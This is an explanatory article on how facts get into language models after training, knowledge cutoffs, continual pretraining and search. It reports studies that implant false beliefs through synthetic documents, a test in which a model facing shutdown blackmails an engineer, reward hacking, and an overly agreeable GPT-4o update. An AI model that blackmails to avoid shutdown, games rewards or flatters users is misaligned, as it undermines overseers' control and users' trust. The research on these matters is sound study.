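*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared AlphaEdit with two other ways of getting a model to treat a false statement as true: a persuasive system prompt (hidden instructions at the start of a conversation) and synthetic document fine-tuning. The experiments used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had already been through alignment tuning. The statements were false because a model is unlikely to accept such statements already, which makes each method's effect easier to see.

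For each statement, they wrote a description several paragraphs long of a world in which it is true. A language model then proposed kinds of document, such as news articles, textbooks and research papers, thought of specific examples, wrote them and revised them. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each for around $80. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web texts, because without these the trained model tended to bring up the new fact when answering unrelated questions. They then trained the model on the mixture for one pass, using next-token prediction as in pretraining.

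Slocum and colleagues tested 24 statements for "depth of belief", meaning how far the model treats a new statement like something it learned in pretraining. To test generality, they gave the model tasks where the fact mattered but wasn't mentioned. For the cake example, these included writing code for a smart oven, explaining safety rules in a bakery and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The prompted model and the model trained on documents both used most of the new facts in these tasks. AlphaEdit usually changed one consequence of a fact and left the others unchanged.

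To test robustness, they told the model that its recent training had contained something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the fact over four turns. The prompted model often abandoned the fact, but the model trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes cited supporting details from the invented world. Longer reasoning made little difference. After they trained the reasoning model Qwen3-32B to accept the higher baking temperature, it recalled that 350 degrees was common advice and still recommended 450.

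The third test used probes trained on ordinary true and false statements to check how the model represented the new facts internally. With both prompting and document training, the probes generally classified the new statement as true and the fact it replaced as false. Slocum and colleagues then ran a harder test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, training probes specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. The results for document training depended on how plausible the falsehood was.

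| Kind of false statement | Example | Could the stricter probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Not in three cases out of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
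| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

The generated documents used more words expressing surprise than web text does, and the probe may have picked up on that, so detection doesn't prove that the model treats a statement as false. But implausible facts also held up poorly in the model's behaviour. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, then identified it as an error when asked to find mistakes in a text. The probability that the original model gave to a false statement in a multiple-choice question was a good predictor of how well training would implant it. In the associative-memory account, a well-established fact starts with a large lead over the alternatives, and too many other facts depend on the law of gravity for documents about it to replace them all.

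The model began to accept most statements after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. That is a lot of text for one fact, but the new statements had to replace old ones and come with a whole invented background. For plausible facts, repeating a much smaller set of documents worked equally well. Slocum and colleagues also kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different instructions were used to produce them. Paraphrases of the description did about as well as varied documents on direct questions but clearly worse when the model had to apply the fact elsewhere, so a test that uses only direct questions would miss the difference.

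### Facts added after alignment

Llama 3.3 was already a tuned chat model, so these results show that a developer can add facts after alignment. Success depends on the kind of training rather than when it happens, and this method is closer to pretraining than to alignment tuning. The model is trained to predict nearly every token in the documents, which are mixed with an equal number of ordinary web texts.

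Slocum and colleagues also tried replacing the documents with invented conversations about the same facts. When they computed the loss only on the assistant's replies, as is usual, the model learned the facts less well than it had from documents. When they also included the user's messages, the conversations worked as well as documents. Leaving out the prompt, which here means the user's messages, is the only difference between the loss formulas for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Including those messages probably helps because they also mention the subject, which gives the model more contexts in which to predict it.

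Adding a fact about a recent event doesn't remove what the model has learned about its own cutoff. The original Llama declined to answer questions about events after that date about 50 per cent of the time, on the grounds that they were too recent. After training on documents about those events, it still declined about 20 per cent of the time. Slocum and colleagues excluded these refusals from their scores, which therefore overstate how often a user would get the new fact. The original model also agreed with many of the false statements about recent events, because they denied surprising things that had really happened, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria.

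Training on one fact at a time also has practical drawbacks. Each new fact needs its own documents and training run, and Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* that models trained this way became worse at telling real things from invented ones. They tried training a single model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by a marked section of the prompt that stated the fact. They then put facts the model had never seen into that section. On simple questions, the share of replies that used the fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9 per cent before training to 65 per cent after 100 training facts and 86 per cent after 10,000. The model abandoned the fact more easily when users disagreed, and did worst on events after its cutoff. It also needs the new fact in its prompt every time, because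 training taught it to treat that section as knowledge and did not put the fact itself into the weights.

### Documents about a constitution

Anthropic uses document training for alignment itself. Its constitution for its model Claude describes how Claude should behave and why. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained base models on generated documents about this constitution and on stories about AI systems that act well. They did the alignment tuning afterward, on ordinary conversations.

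Kutasov and colleagues compared training on the documents with training on conversations in which a user asked about Claude's values and the assistant replied with the same information. Training on every kind of document they tried gave better results on tests of factual recall and hallucination. They suggest that models have already learned to pick up true information from documents, whereas a conversation can teach a model either that the information is true or that the assistant makes things up on this subject. Schulman worried about the second possibility when fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts, and here those facts are about the model itself.

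The training also changed how the models behaved. In one test, a fictional company is about to shut the model down, and the model has information it could use to blackmail an engineer. Training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of document training lasted through later reinforcement learning. Models that remembered more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, but the facts may not have caused the improvement, because the stories also gave the models examples of good conduct to imitate. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, so they had learned some things about Claude without fully applying them to themselves.

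*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a case in which training on documents failed to change a model's behaviour as intended. The study concerns reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring to earn a reward without doing the task properly. Learning to reward hack can make a model behave badly in other ways. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and repair flaws. The documents totalled about 200 million tokens, ten times as much generated text as Slocum and colleagues used per fact, but they did not prevent the wider bad behaviour when the model later learned to reward hack. Anthropic trained on its documents before chat tuning, while this study did so afterwards, which may explain part of the difference in results. However, the two studies also taught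 different ideas and tested different behaviour.

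## What does a published knowledge cutoff mean?

A developer can add facts to a finished model, but most of what a chat model knows about recent events still depends on when its training text ends. Depending on the developer, the published knowledge cutoff may be the date of the latest training text or the date, often earlier, through which the developer considers the model's knowledge reliable. Researchers can also measure an effective cutoff by testing when a model's knowledge starts to decline, and this can be years before the published date.

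### Training date and reliable date

Anthropic publishes two cutoff dates for its models. Its *Models overview* defines the reliable knowledge cutoff as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", and the training data cutoff as the broader date range of the training data. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's *Choosing a model* gave January 2025 as the reliable date and July 2025 as the training date, so the model had trained on six months of text that Anthropic didn't expect it to know well. For Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the two dates are the same. Training on recent text may have improved, or Anthropic may have changed how it chooses the reliable date.

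A model's reliable knowledge cutoff is easy to confuse with its training data cutoff. In the help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Anthropic states that Sonnet 4.6 was trained on data up to August 2025 and Haiku 4.5 on data up to July 2025. But August is Sonnet's reliable knowledge cutoff, while July is Haiku's training data cutoff, so the models look one month apart when they are six months apart on either measure.

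OpenAI gives a single date without specifying which kind it is. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives two dates, which apply to different subjects. It puts the model's cutoff at March 2026 but says that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, like that of the rest of the Gemini 3 family.

The table covers selected models from late 2025 and 2026. The Claude dates come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, *Claude Fable 5* and transparency page (Anthropic, 2026). The cutoff for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and its release date comes from *How stale is your AI?* (Jozefiak, 2026), a tracker of 20 models. Google gives the cutoff for Gemma 4, whose weights anyone can download. For the Google models, the release column shows the date of the model card in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. Where a developer names only a month, the gap runs from the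 end of that month.

| Model | Published cutoff | Release | Gap at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 months |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | October 2026 | 3 to 4 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 months |
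| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026, or January 2025 in some domains | 2 September 2026 | 5 or 19 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | 18 November 2025 | nearly 10 months |
| Gemma 4 (open weights) | January 2025 | 2 April 2026 | 14 months |

For GPT-6 Astra, the gap from the end of April to 3 September 2026 is 126 days. Most users waited slightly longer, because OpenAI gave the model to a limited set of organisations first. The gap keeps growing while people use the model, and by 5 December 2026 it was 219 days. Anthropic has promised not to retire Fable 5.1 before September 2027, when its knowledge will be at least 14 months old.

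A newer model doesn't necessarily have a later knowledge cutoff. Google gave the same cutoff, January 2025, for Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma 4. Many developers publish no cutoff. In mid-September 2026, Jozefiak found one for only 10 of the 20 models he checked, though this is a slight undercount because he lists none for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which does have a published cutoff.

### Why the last months are thin

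People keep writing about a month's events for years. An event in June first appears in news reports, and later in court rulings, biographies, encyclopaedia articles and passing mentions in texts about something else. A crawl that stops on 30 June misses the later text. As an invented example, suppose that a share $1-e^{-t/12}$ of all the text that will ever be written about an event exists $t$ months after it. Training data that ends one month after the event would then contain 8 per cent of that text, rising to 39 per cent at six months and 86 per cent at two years.

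This matters because the first reports of an event may be little more than copies of one agency story, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model learns little it can use from a single fixed wording. Most of the text about an election or a war may appear within weeks, so a model can learn a good deal about one even close to the cutoff. The loss is probably greatest for things that become important slowly, such as a scientific result or a politician's early career.

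Facts that change have a further problem, because old copies of web pages stay in circulation. Suppose the training text contains five copies of a page about a town, four from when Smith was mayor and one from after Jones took over, with the same wording otherwise. If the model gives "Smith" a probability of $q$ and "Jones" the rest, its average loss on the name is

$$-0.8\ln q - 0.2\ln(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.8$. The model will name Smith, even though the training data contains the right answer and the developer's published cutoff is after Jones took office. The loss doesn't take account of which copy is newer.

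### Wikipedia as it stood in 2019

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the idea of an effective cutoff and measured it systematically for eight families of open models. They collected the 5,000 most-edited Wikipedia pages in monthly versions from April 2016 to April 2023, then checked which month's versions each model predicted best. Their measure was perplexity,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right),$$

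which is the exponential of the average next-token loss from pretraining. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. They measured the first 512 tokens of each page, dropped the most extreme 2.5 per cent of values at either end and averaged the rest for each month. The effective cutoff for Wikipedia is the month with the lowest average.

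Three model families trained on a collection called the Pile best predicted Wikipedia pages as they stood in March 2020, the date of the collection's Wikipedia copy. RedPajama, a newer family, was trained on a Wikipedia copy from March 2023 but best predicted the pages as they stood in mid-2019, nearly four years earlier.

Cheng and colleagues looked for the reason in the training data. More than 80 per cent of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data came from versions older than 2023, mostly through the web archive Common Crawl. A crawl from 2023 contains many pages that other sites copied from Wikipedia years before. Another dataset, RefinedWeb, excludes the Wikipedia site altogether, but a model trained only on that data still best matched Wikipedia as it stood around January 2020, because the copies on other sites remained.

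Developers try to remove duplicates, but their programs miss many. Cheng and colleagues found copies of the same page that differed only in spacing or in the numbering of citations. Removing duplicates can even make a model's knowledge older. The Pile deliberately includes its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. When developers trained the same model on a version without repeats, the sharp low point disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier, because the repeats no longer outweighed the older copies from the web.

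The same model can have different effective cutoffs for different kinds of text. The team repeated the test with 500 New York Times articles from each month. These articles don't go through dozens of versions after publication, and the effective cutoffs of the models they could test matched the end of the crawled data in early 2020. A published cutoff may therefore be a fair guide to which news stories a model has seen, but a poor guide to how current its knowledge is of facts that need updating, such as tax rules.

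Perplexity over a whole page measures how familiar the wording is to the model, so it can't tell us whether the model would name the old mayor or the new one. The most-edited pages also have unusually many versions in circulation, so the effect is probably weaker for most topics.

### Answers from 2019

In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2 questions whose answers change over time. The model's pretraining data ran to September 2022, but its replies best matched the facts of 2019. The 20,148 questions came from Wikipedia tables that record, for example, who held a post in which year, and each had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. The researchers scored each reply from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with the right answer for a given year.

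They then tried to make the model answer as of 2022. One method put the year in the prompt, along with five solved examples. The others fine-tuned the model on questions about different Wikipedia pages, without stating any year in the prompt. Teaching the model unfamiliar facts might encourage hallucination, so they used the 5,000 questions for which its own sampled answers came closest to the right one. In an "adaptive" version, the target for each question was the most recent answer the model seemed to know.

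| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | Score on 2022 answers | Score on the best-fitting year |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Year and examples in the prompt | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned on 2022 answers | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Fine-tuned on the newest answer it knew | 25.7 | 57.9 |

Fine-tuning raised the score on 2022 answers by 62 per cent, but the last column hardly changed. The model had become more likely to give a recent answer from those it had already learned, without learning more answers. This is the kind of change that the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts. In the mayor example, tuning would make Jones the most likely answer, up from a probability of only 0.2.

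The researchers also tested whether practice with the question format explained the gain. Training on the same kinds of questions with answers from random years did not make the model's answers more recent. Training on Natural Questions, a set of Google queries, shifted them towards 2017, probably because the set dates from about then. A version of Llama 2 with ordinary alignment tuning scored 16.2 on the 2022 answers, slightly below the untuned model. Developers who want current answers therefore have to train for them, and old tuning data can make a model's answers older.

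Even after tuning, the model scored only half as high for 2022 as for 2019, the year it was easiest to align to. Its training data contained fewer mentions of the 2022 answers, and for many questions the model had probably never stored them.

### A quiz about daily events

Such tests don't need access to the weights. In August 2026, a blogger quizzed many OpenAI and Anthropic models on Wikipedia's daily lists of events, with eight possible answers per question. A model with no information about a month should get about 12.5 per cent right by chance, so its effective cutoff is roughly where its score falls to that level. The results are estimates, and any conclusions from them about how companies train their models are speculative.

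The Claude models from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5 all appeared to have knowledge of events up to around the end of December 2025. This suggests that they share a single pretraining run, and that Anthropic tuned the resulting base model in different ways. Several base models trained on one dataset would show the same pattern, since the quiz can only detect where the data ends. The knowledge of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models ended in late February 2026, later than that of GPT-5.5, so they probably come from a separate run. The late February estimate is close to the 16 February cutoff that Jozefiak lists for two of the GPT-5.6 models.

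Opus 5 is the odd case. Anthropic gives its cutoff as May 2026 and describes its knowledge as most extensive and reliable up to then. But on the quiz, it scored no higher on questions about recent events than models with a January cutoff. The same was true of questions about software package version numbers.

A quiz can miss thin knowledge, however. If a model knows one event in ten and guesses the rest, it will score about

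$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.125 \approx 21 \text{ per cent}.$$

With 30 questions for a month, pure guessing often gives scores up to 6 points from the expected 12.5 per cent, and occasionally a score of 21 per cent. Opus 5 could therefore know a few facts from the spring of 2026 without the quiz showing it.

### Newer facts from later training

Those scattered facts could come from the later stages of training. A developer may finish collecting pretraining text months before it finishes collecting tuning data. Anthropic lists user data and text generated by other models among the sources for Opus 5.5, and a conversation from June can mention events from that month. Experiments by Raghavendra and colleagues and by Slocum and colleagues showed that training after pretraining can teach a model about events after its base model's cutoff.

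Knowledge added this way will be patchy. Tuning data consists largely of code, mathematics and office tasks, so it may cover a new software library but not a change of government in the same week. Google says Gemini 3.8 Flash's knowledge extends to March 2026 in some domains but only to January 2025 in others, which fits this pattern. Google doesn't explain the difference, but later training on top of an older base model would produce it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* had listed March 2026 as the cutoff for an earlier model and mentioned no difference between domains.

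One correct answer about a recent event is poor evidence of a model's cutoff, because the model may have learned nothing else from that month. A refusal is also poor evidence, because a model may refuse to state a recent fact it has learned, as Slocum and colleagues' Llama model sometimes did.

### What year does the model think it is?

Unless the prompt includes the current date, a model can only infer it from pretraining text, which was all written in the past. That text has little coverage of the last few months before the cutoff, which makes the cutoff look earlier than it is. It also doesn't indicate how long after the cutoff people will be using the model.

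The delay between a model's cutoff and its use is longer than one might expect. If people use GPT-6 Astra at a steady rate for exactly one year from its release, the average conversation will take place in early March 2027, ten months after the cutoff. About a third of all conversations will happen in 2026 and two thirds in 2027, so without other information about the date, the model's best guess for the current year is 2027. But its training text ends in April 2026 and hardly ever refers to 2027 as the present. If the model follows that text, it will answer 2026 at the latest, and quite possibly 2025.

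Tuning can shift this guess. In the August quiz, the blogger also asked each model for today's date. The replies roughly followed the effective cutoffs, but models that seemed to share a base model gave different dates. Opus 4.7 gave an earlier date than Sonnet 5, which gave an earlier one than Fable 5 or Opus 5. The most likely reason is that tuning on newer conversations changed the models' guesses without adding much knowledge of the news.

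A model asked for its own cutoff has even less information to draw on. A developer can teach it the date in tuning, as it can teach the model its name. Otherwise, the model has to rely on training text about language models, most of which covers older ones. Several models in the August test gave an older model's name when asked what they were, and Sonnet 5 regularly called itself GPT-4. The training text evidently includes conversations with older chatbots, and a model that learns a name from them can learn a cutoff date too. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026) reports that the maintainers of Alibaba's Qwen models call self-reported cutoffs unreliable, because nobody trains the models to identify themselves.

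The usual remedy is to supply the date, and sometimes the news, in the system prompt. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for about two and a half weeks to comply with US export controls. Willison (2026) reproduced the part of Opus 5's system prompt that describes the suspension. According to the prompt, these events came after the model's training data ended, the notice is the model's only source of information about them, and the model should confirm them if a user asks.

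## Why do deployed chat models still have knowledge cutoffs?

The gap between a model's cutoff and its release has shrunk a good deal. According to TechTarget, GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with knowledge up to September 2021, a gap of more than 17 months. For Claude Fable 5.1, it was two months.

If the knowledge is $g$ months old at release, and the developer replaces the model after $s$ months of steady use, its average age in use is

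$$g + \frac{s}{2}.$$

With $g = 2$ and $s = 6$, this comes to five months. Faster preparation could remove at most two of those months. To reduce the other three, the developer would have to replace the model more often or change its weights while people are using it.

### From data collection to release

TechTarget lists GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff as October 2023, while OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give November. OpenAI's *GPT-4o system card* says outside safety testers worked on the model from early March to late June 2024, and OpenAI released it on 13 May. OpenAI therefore had a version ready for outside testers roughly three or four months after the data ended, and released the model about ten weeks later.

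During the first of these periods, a developer filters the text, removes duplicates and begins pretraining, which can take months for a large model. Alignment tuning and further tests follow. The steps overlap, since OpenAI gave more than 100 testers versions from different stages of training. Testing continued for about six weeks after the release, perhaps because OpenAI held back the advanced voice features until later that year.

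### Seven more months for GPT-4o

On 29 January 2025, OpenAI moved GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff in ChatGPT from November 2023 to June 2024. This reduced the cutoff's age from 14 months to 7. By the time OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, the cutoff was over 19 months old.

A developer can therefore update a deployed model without changing its name. OpenAI doesn't explain how it did this. It may have continued pretraining the old base model or trained a new one. The update changed more than GPT-4o's knowledge, since it also improved the model's work with images and mathematics and made it use more emoji.

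The release notes run from July 2024 to August 2026, and no other entry announces a later cutoff for an existing model. OpenAI usually supplies newer knowledge by releasing a new model. For example, GPT-5.4 reached ChatGPT in March 2026 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July. A company that replaces its main model every few months has little to gain from updating the old one's knowledge. This may be the simplest explanation for why cutoffs persist, though OpenAI doesn't give it as a reason.

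### The cost of training

Developers have published little about why they don't update released weights, so most of the other reasons come from researchers or have to be inferred. The most obvious is cost, since no developer would want to repeat all of pretraining every month to add one month of text. But developers can avoid repeating it by using continued pretraining, which starts from the existing base model.

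In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) compared updating a model with retraining it from scratch. They divided web text from Common Crawl into 114 monthly collections, from May 2013 to July 2024. They pretrained a model of 3 billion weights on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then updated it with about 2.9 billion tokens for each later month. They also trained seven models from scratch, with cutoffs roughly two years apart, each on all the text available up to its cutoff.

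A model trained only on new text loses some of what it learned from the old. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes old text into each update. If an update uses $B$ tokens in month $t$ and a share $\alpha$ of them is new, each earlier month supplies

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)B}{t-1}$$

tokens. With $\alpha = 1/2$, the last update takes half its text from July 2024 and about 13 million tokens from each of the 113 earlier months.

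The table shows how much worse each method predicted web text than a model trained from scratch on the whole period. Each number is a difference in log perplexity, so 0.01 means about 1 per cent higher perplexity, and a negative number means the method predicted better than that model.

| Method | Total training tokens | Text from earlier months | Text from the current month |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 |
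| Equal shares from all months so far | 440 billion | 0.001 | 0.044 |
| Half new, half old | 440 billion | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Half new, half old, with a learning rate that falls over the years | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| Retraining from scratch about every two years | 1,160 billion | −0.003 | 0.037 |

Continued pretraining on half old and half new text, with a falling learning rate, performed almost as well on old text as retraining from scratch every two years. It used 2.6 times less computing power and performed better on current text, because a model retrained on that schedule is often a year or more out of date.

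The best mix depends on the subject. Replay made the model worse at predicting the documentation of PyTorch, a software library from 2016, because much of the old text predates the library. It helped with NumPy, which is much older, though retraining from scratch helped more. Retraining also scored slightly higher on 22 general tests, with 50.6 per cent against 50.1 for the half-and-half mix. The models were small, and most of the tests measured how well they predicted text, not whether they answered questions correctly.

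The right learning rate also depends on how often the developer updates the model. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes an earlier recipe that raises the learning rate again for each update and replays a small amount of old text. Models of up to 10 billion weights lost almost nothing with it. For monthly updates, Li and colleagues got the best results on new text with a peak rate one-thirtieth of that in the original pretraining. Researchers are also looking for better ways to choose the old text. *When to Review* (2026) proposes a schedule for each example, so that training returns more often to those the model is losing.

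Cost is thus a good reason not to retrain from scratch every month, but a weaker reason not to refresh a model at all.

### New answers for old ones

Forgetting is a better-documented obstacle, though how much a model forgets depends heavily on the method. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) updated six open base models of 1 to 8 billion weights with educational web pages collected after each model's cutoff. They tested the models on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions drawn from daily news. Five of the six improved on events both before and after the cutoff.

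The improvement on earlier events probably occurs because new web crawls contain a good deal of old text, even without deliberate replay. Some 60 to 70 per cent of the addresses in a new crawl had already appeared in earlier ones.

These averages hide many changes in individual answers. On multiple-choice questions about events after its cutoff, OLMo 2 7B went from wrong to right on 11.8 per cent and from right to wrong on 6.0 per cent. Across all their training runs, Öncel and colleagues found that, in percentage points,

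$$\text{answers lost} \approx 0.6 \times \text{answers gained} + 2.5.$$

An update that gains 20 points of new correct answers would lose about 14.5 points of old ones, and one that gains only 5 would lose 5.5, leaving the model slightly worse. Some of these losses come from guessing rather than forgetting. If a model guesses on 40 per cent of the true-or-false questions both before and after the update, 10 per cent of all its answers will go from right to wrong by chance alone, and another 10 per cent from wrong to right.

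Each update ran on just one machine with eight processors. The two models tracked during training gained most of the benefit in the first third of the run. Six billion tokens of carefully selected text worked about as well as 40 billion tokens of a broader selection. Models pretrained on more text relative to their size tended to learn less, although Llama 3.1 8B didn't fit this pattern, and six models are too few to be sure. If the pattern holds, companies that train their models for a very long time will find them harder to update.

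Adding facts one at a time works much less well than adding a large batch of mixed text. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3 4B twenty invented facts in sequence, including that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. When they trained the model on each fact by repeating one statement, it ended up answering 1 per cent of questions about the first nineteen facts correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46 per cent correctly.

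Whether a model remembered an old fact depended almost entirely on how it was taught the later ones. In a second experiment, researchers taught a model one fact and then ten more. When the first fact had varied examples and the later ones had repeated statements, the model answered 7.8 per cent of questions about the first fact. When the first fact had repeated statements and the later ones had varied examples, it answered 47.8 per cent. A day's news contains far more than twenty facts, so a model that learned each story as it arrived would soon start forgetting earlier ones.

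### Tuning and testing again

Continued pretraining normally updates the base model, but people use the tuned one, so Öncel and colleagues put two of their refreshed models through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Both models kept the new knowledge after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then raised the news scores of the refreshed OLMo 2 7B and slightly lowered those of the refreshed Llama 3.1 8B. Öncel and colleagues recommend refreshing a model before fine-tuning, so the developer has to repeat the alignment tuning after every refresh.

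A developer who updates a deployed model also has to repeat its tests. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of an update is the loss of the model's certification, not the computing time. Benchmark reports, safety reviews, customers' own tests and outside approvals all refer to one exact set of weights, so once the weights change, nobody can be sure that the results still hold.

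The paper argues this without measuring the cost, but OpenAI's experience supports it. In April 2025, the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too agreeable. In June, it withdrew a version of o4-mini that was less than a week old. That version was meant to improve the length of answers, but automatic monitoring found an increase in flagged content. Neither update was meant to add news, but both show that a change made for one purpose can affect something else. A developer who adds six months of web text has at least as much reason to check for side effects.

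### Unchecked text and stable versions

Frequent updates also leave less time to check the training text. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) considers an assistant that learns from what people tell it, such as changes to a university's regulations. Training on the claims that surprise the model most would skip what it already knows, but it would also select false claims about familiar facts, which are very surprising too. The paper recommends checking the evidence separately and never choosing what to learn by surprise alone. Even with this check, updates lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points on facts that they were not meant to change.

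For the large chat models, this reason is an inference. Their pretraining text already includes falsehoods from the open web. Newer text carries the same kind of risk, but false reports in it may not have been corrected yet when the developer collects it. A search system can also find false pages, but its operator can delete a page quickly, while removing a false fact from the weights may take another round of training.

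Business customers have their own reason to want fixed weights. A company that has tested a model on its insurance forms needs the same model to handle those forms next week. Gabe Goodhart, an architect at IBM, said in the company's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, "Modern AI relies on static weights to build trust." He added that a continuously learning model could come to behave differently for different users.

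OpenAI's model naming fits this explanation. In March 2025, it gave developers an improved GPT-4o under a name that always points to the latest version, and planned to offer the improvements later in a model with a fixed date, so customers could choose between improvements and stability. But this can't be the whole explanation for ChatGPT, where OpenAI changes models without waiting for each user to agree. In February, March and May 2026, it updated the style or tone of its fast "Instant" models without announcing a later cutoff.

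### How far continual learning has got

Continual learning means a model keeps learning over time without losing what it learned before. In January 2026, Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* described it as one of the biggest unsolved problems in AI. Telling a chatbot that it did well, for example, does not change its weights. But the article also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the problem might be easier than it seems, and that Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

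The leading companies still publish a fixed knowledge cutoff for each new model, which would make little sense if they updated the weights with each day's news. OpenAI doesn't mention a model updated this way in its release notes.

Research prototypes have made some progress. Google's Nested Learning lets some parts of a network change quickly and others slowly. Its prototype, Hope, predicted text better than a standard transformer, but Goodhart said the results don't solve forgetting. *In-Cell Learning* describes a model that keeps learning without changing its released file, which would avoid the certification problem, though one of the eight steps in the argument is still open. Work on actual news can be very small. *PASTA* (2026), for example, updated Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with 128 articles about culture and entertainment.

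Some people in the field doubt that a model needs to learn by changing its weights. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sets out their argument. An employee may need six months to become useful, but if a prompt could hold six months of experience, the model could use it without further training. The same reasoning applies to news, except that nobody knows in advance which of the day's stories a user will ask about. A search engine can find the relevant stories after the user asks.

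### Search in place of training

Retrieval avoids most of these difficulties. A search engine can find a page minutes after someone publishes it, the user can check the source, and the weights the developer tested stay the same. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* recommends retrieval for facts that change often, must be traceable to a document, or may need to be removed. It says training is worth the risk for stable facts in constant use, or where retrieval isn't available.

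In the experiment with invented facts, O'Neill and colleagues also put the relevant fact in the original model's prompt. The model then answered 91 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 46 per cent after twenty rounds of training on varied examples. The real difference is smaller, because they marked the prompted answers more leniently, accepting those that stated the fact without quite answering the question. The prompt also always contained the right fact, whereas a search engine may not find it.

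Training a model on new documents can work nearly as well as retrieving them, as it did with EntiGraph, but EntiGraph needed hundreds of generated tokens for every original one. A search system needs only the original documents.

*LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) measures how much search helps models answer questions about recent news. A language model wrote the questions about events from November and December 2025, and a person checked 200 of them. Each question required information from several articles. The models being tested could make up to five searches and open up to five pages.

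| Model | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0 per cent | 84.5 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0 per cent | 82.0 per cent |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5 per cent | 74.0 per cent |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5 per cent | 60.5 per cent |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 14.0 per cent | 48.0 per cent |

At least some of the correct answers without search were good guesses. One question asked which US agency had struck a Venezuelan dock allegedly used to load drug-smuggling boats, and several models inferred that it was the CIA.

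The models that scored highest without search were not the best at using it. Kimi K2 Thinking formatted its search or page requests incorrectly in 44 per cent of cases. Scores also depended on the search system. GPT-5.2 scored 90 per cent with OpenAI's search tool, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40 per cent with Anthropic's. Zhang and colleagues could not control how many searches these commercial tools made. Newer models may well do better.

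### Knowing when to search

A search tool doesn't help if the model answers from memory. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, gave five commercial models 200 questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025 and 200 about well-known facts. One news question was which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. Every question included "not enough information" as an option, and the models could choose whether to search.

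GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast used search on at least 90 per cent of the news questions and only 1 per cent of the others. Mistral Small used search on 39 of 191 news questions, although it got 38 of those right. It answered the other 152 without searching, and for 90 of them it chose "not enough information" when it could have looked the answer up.

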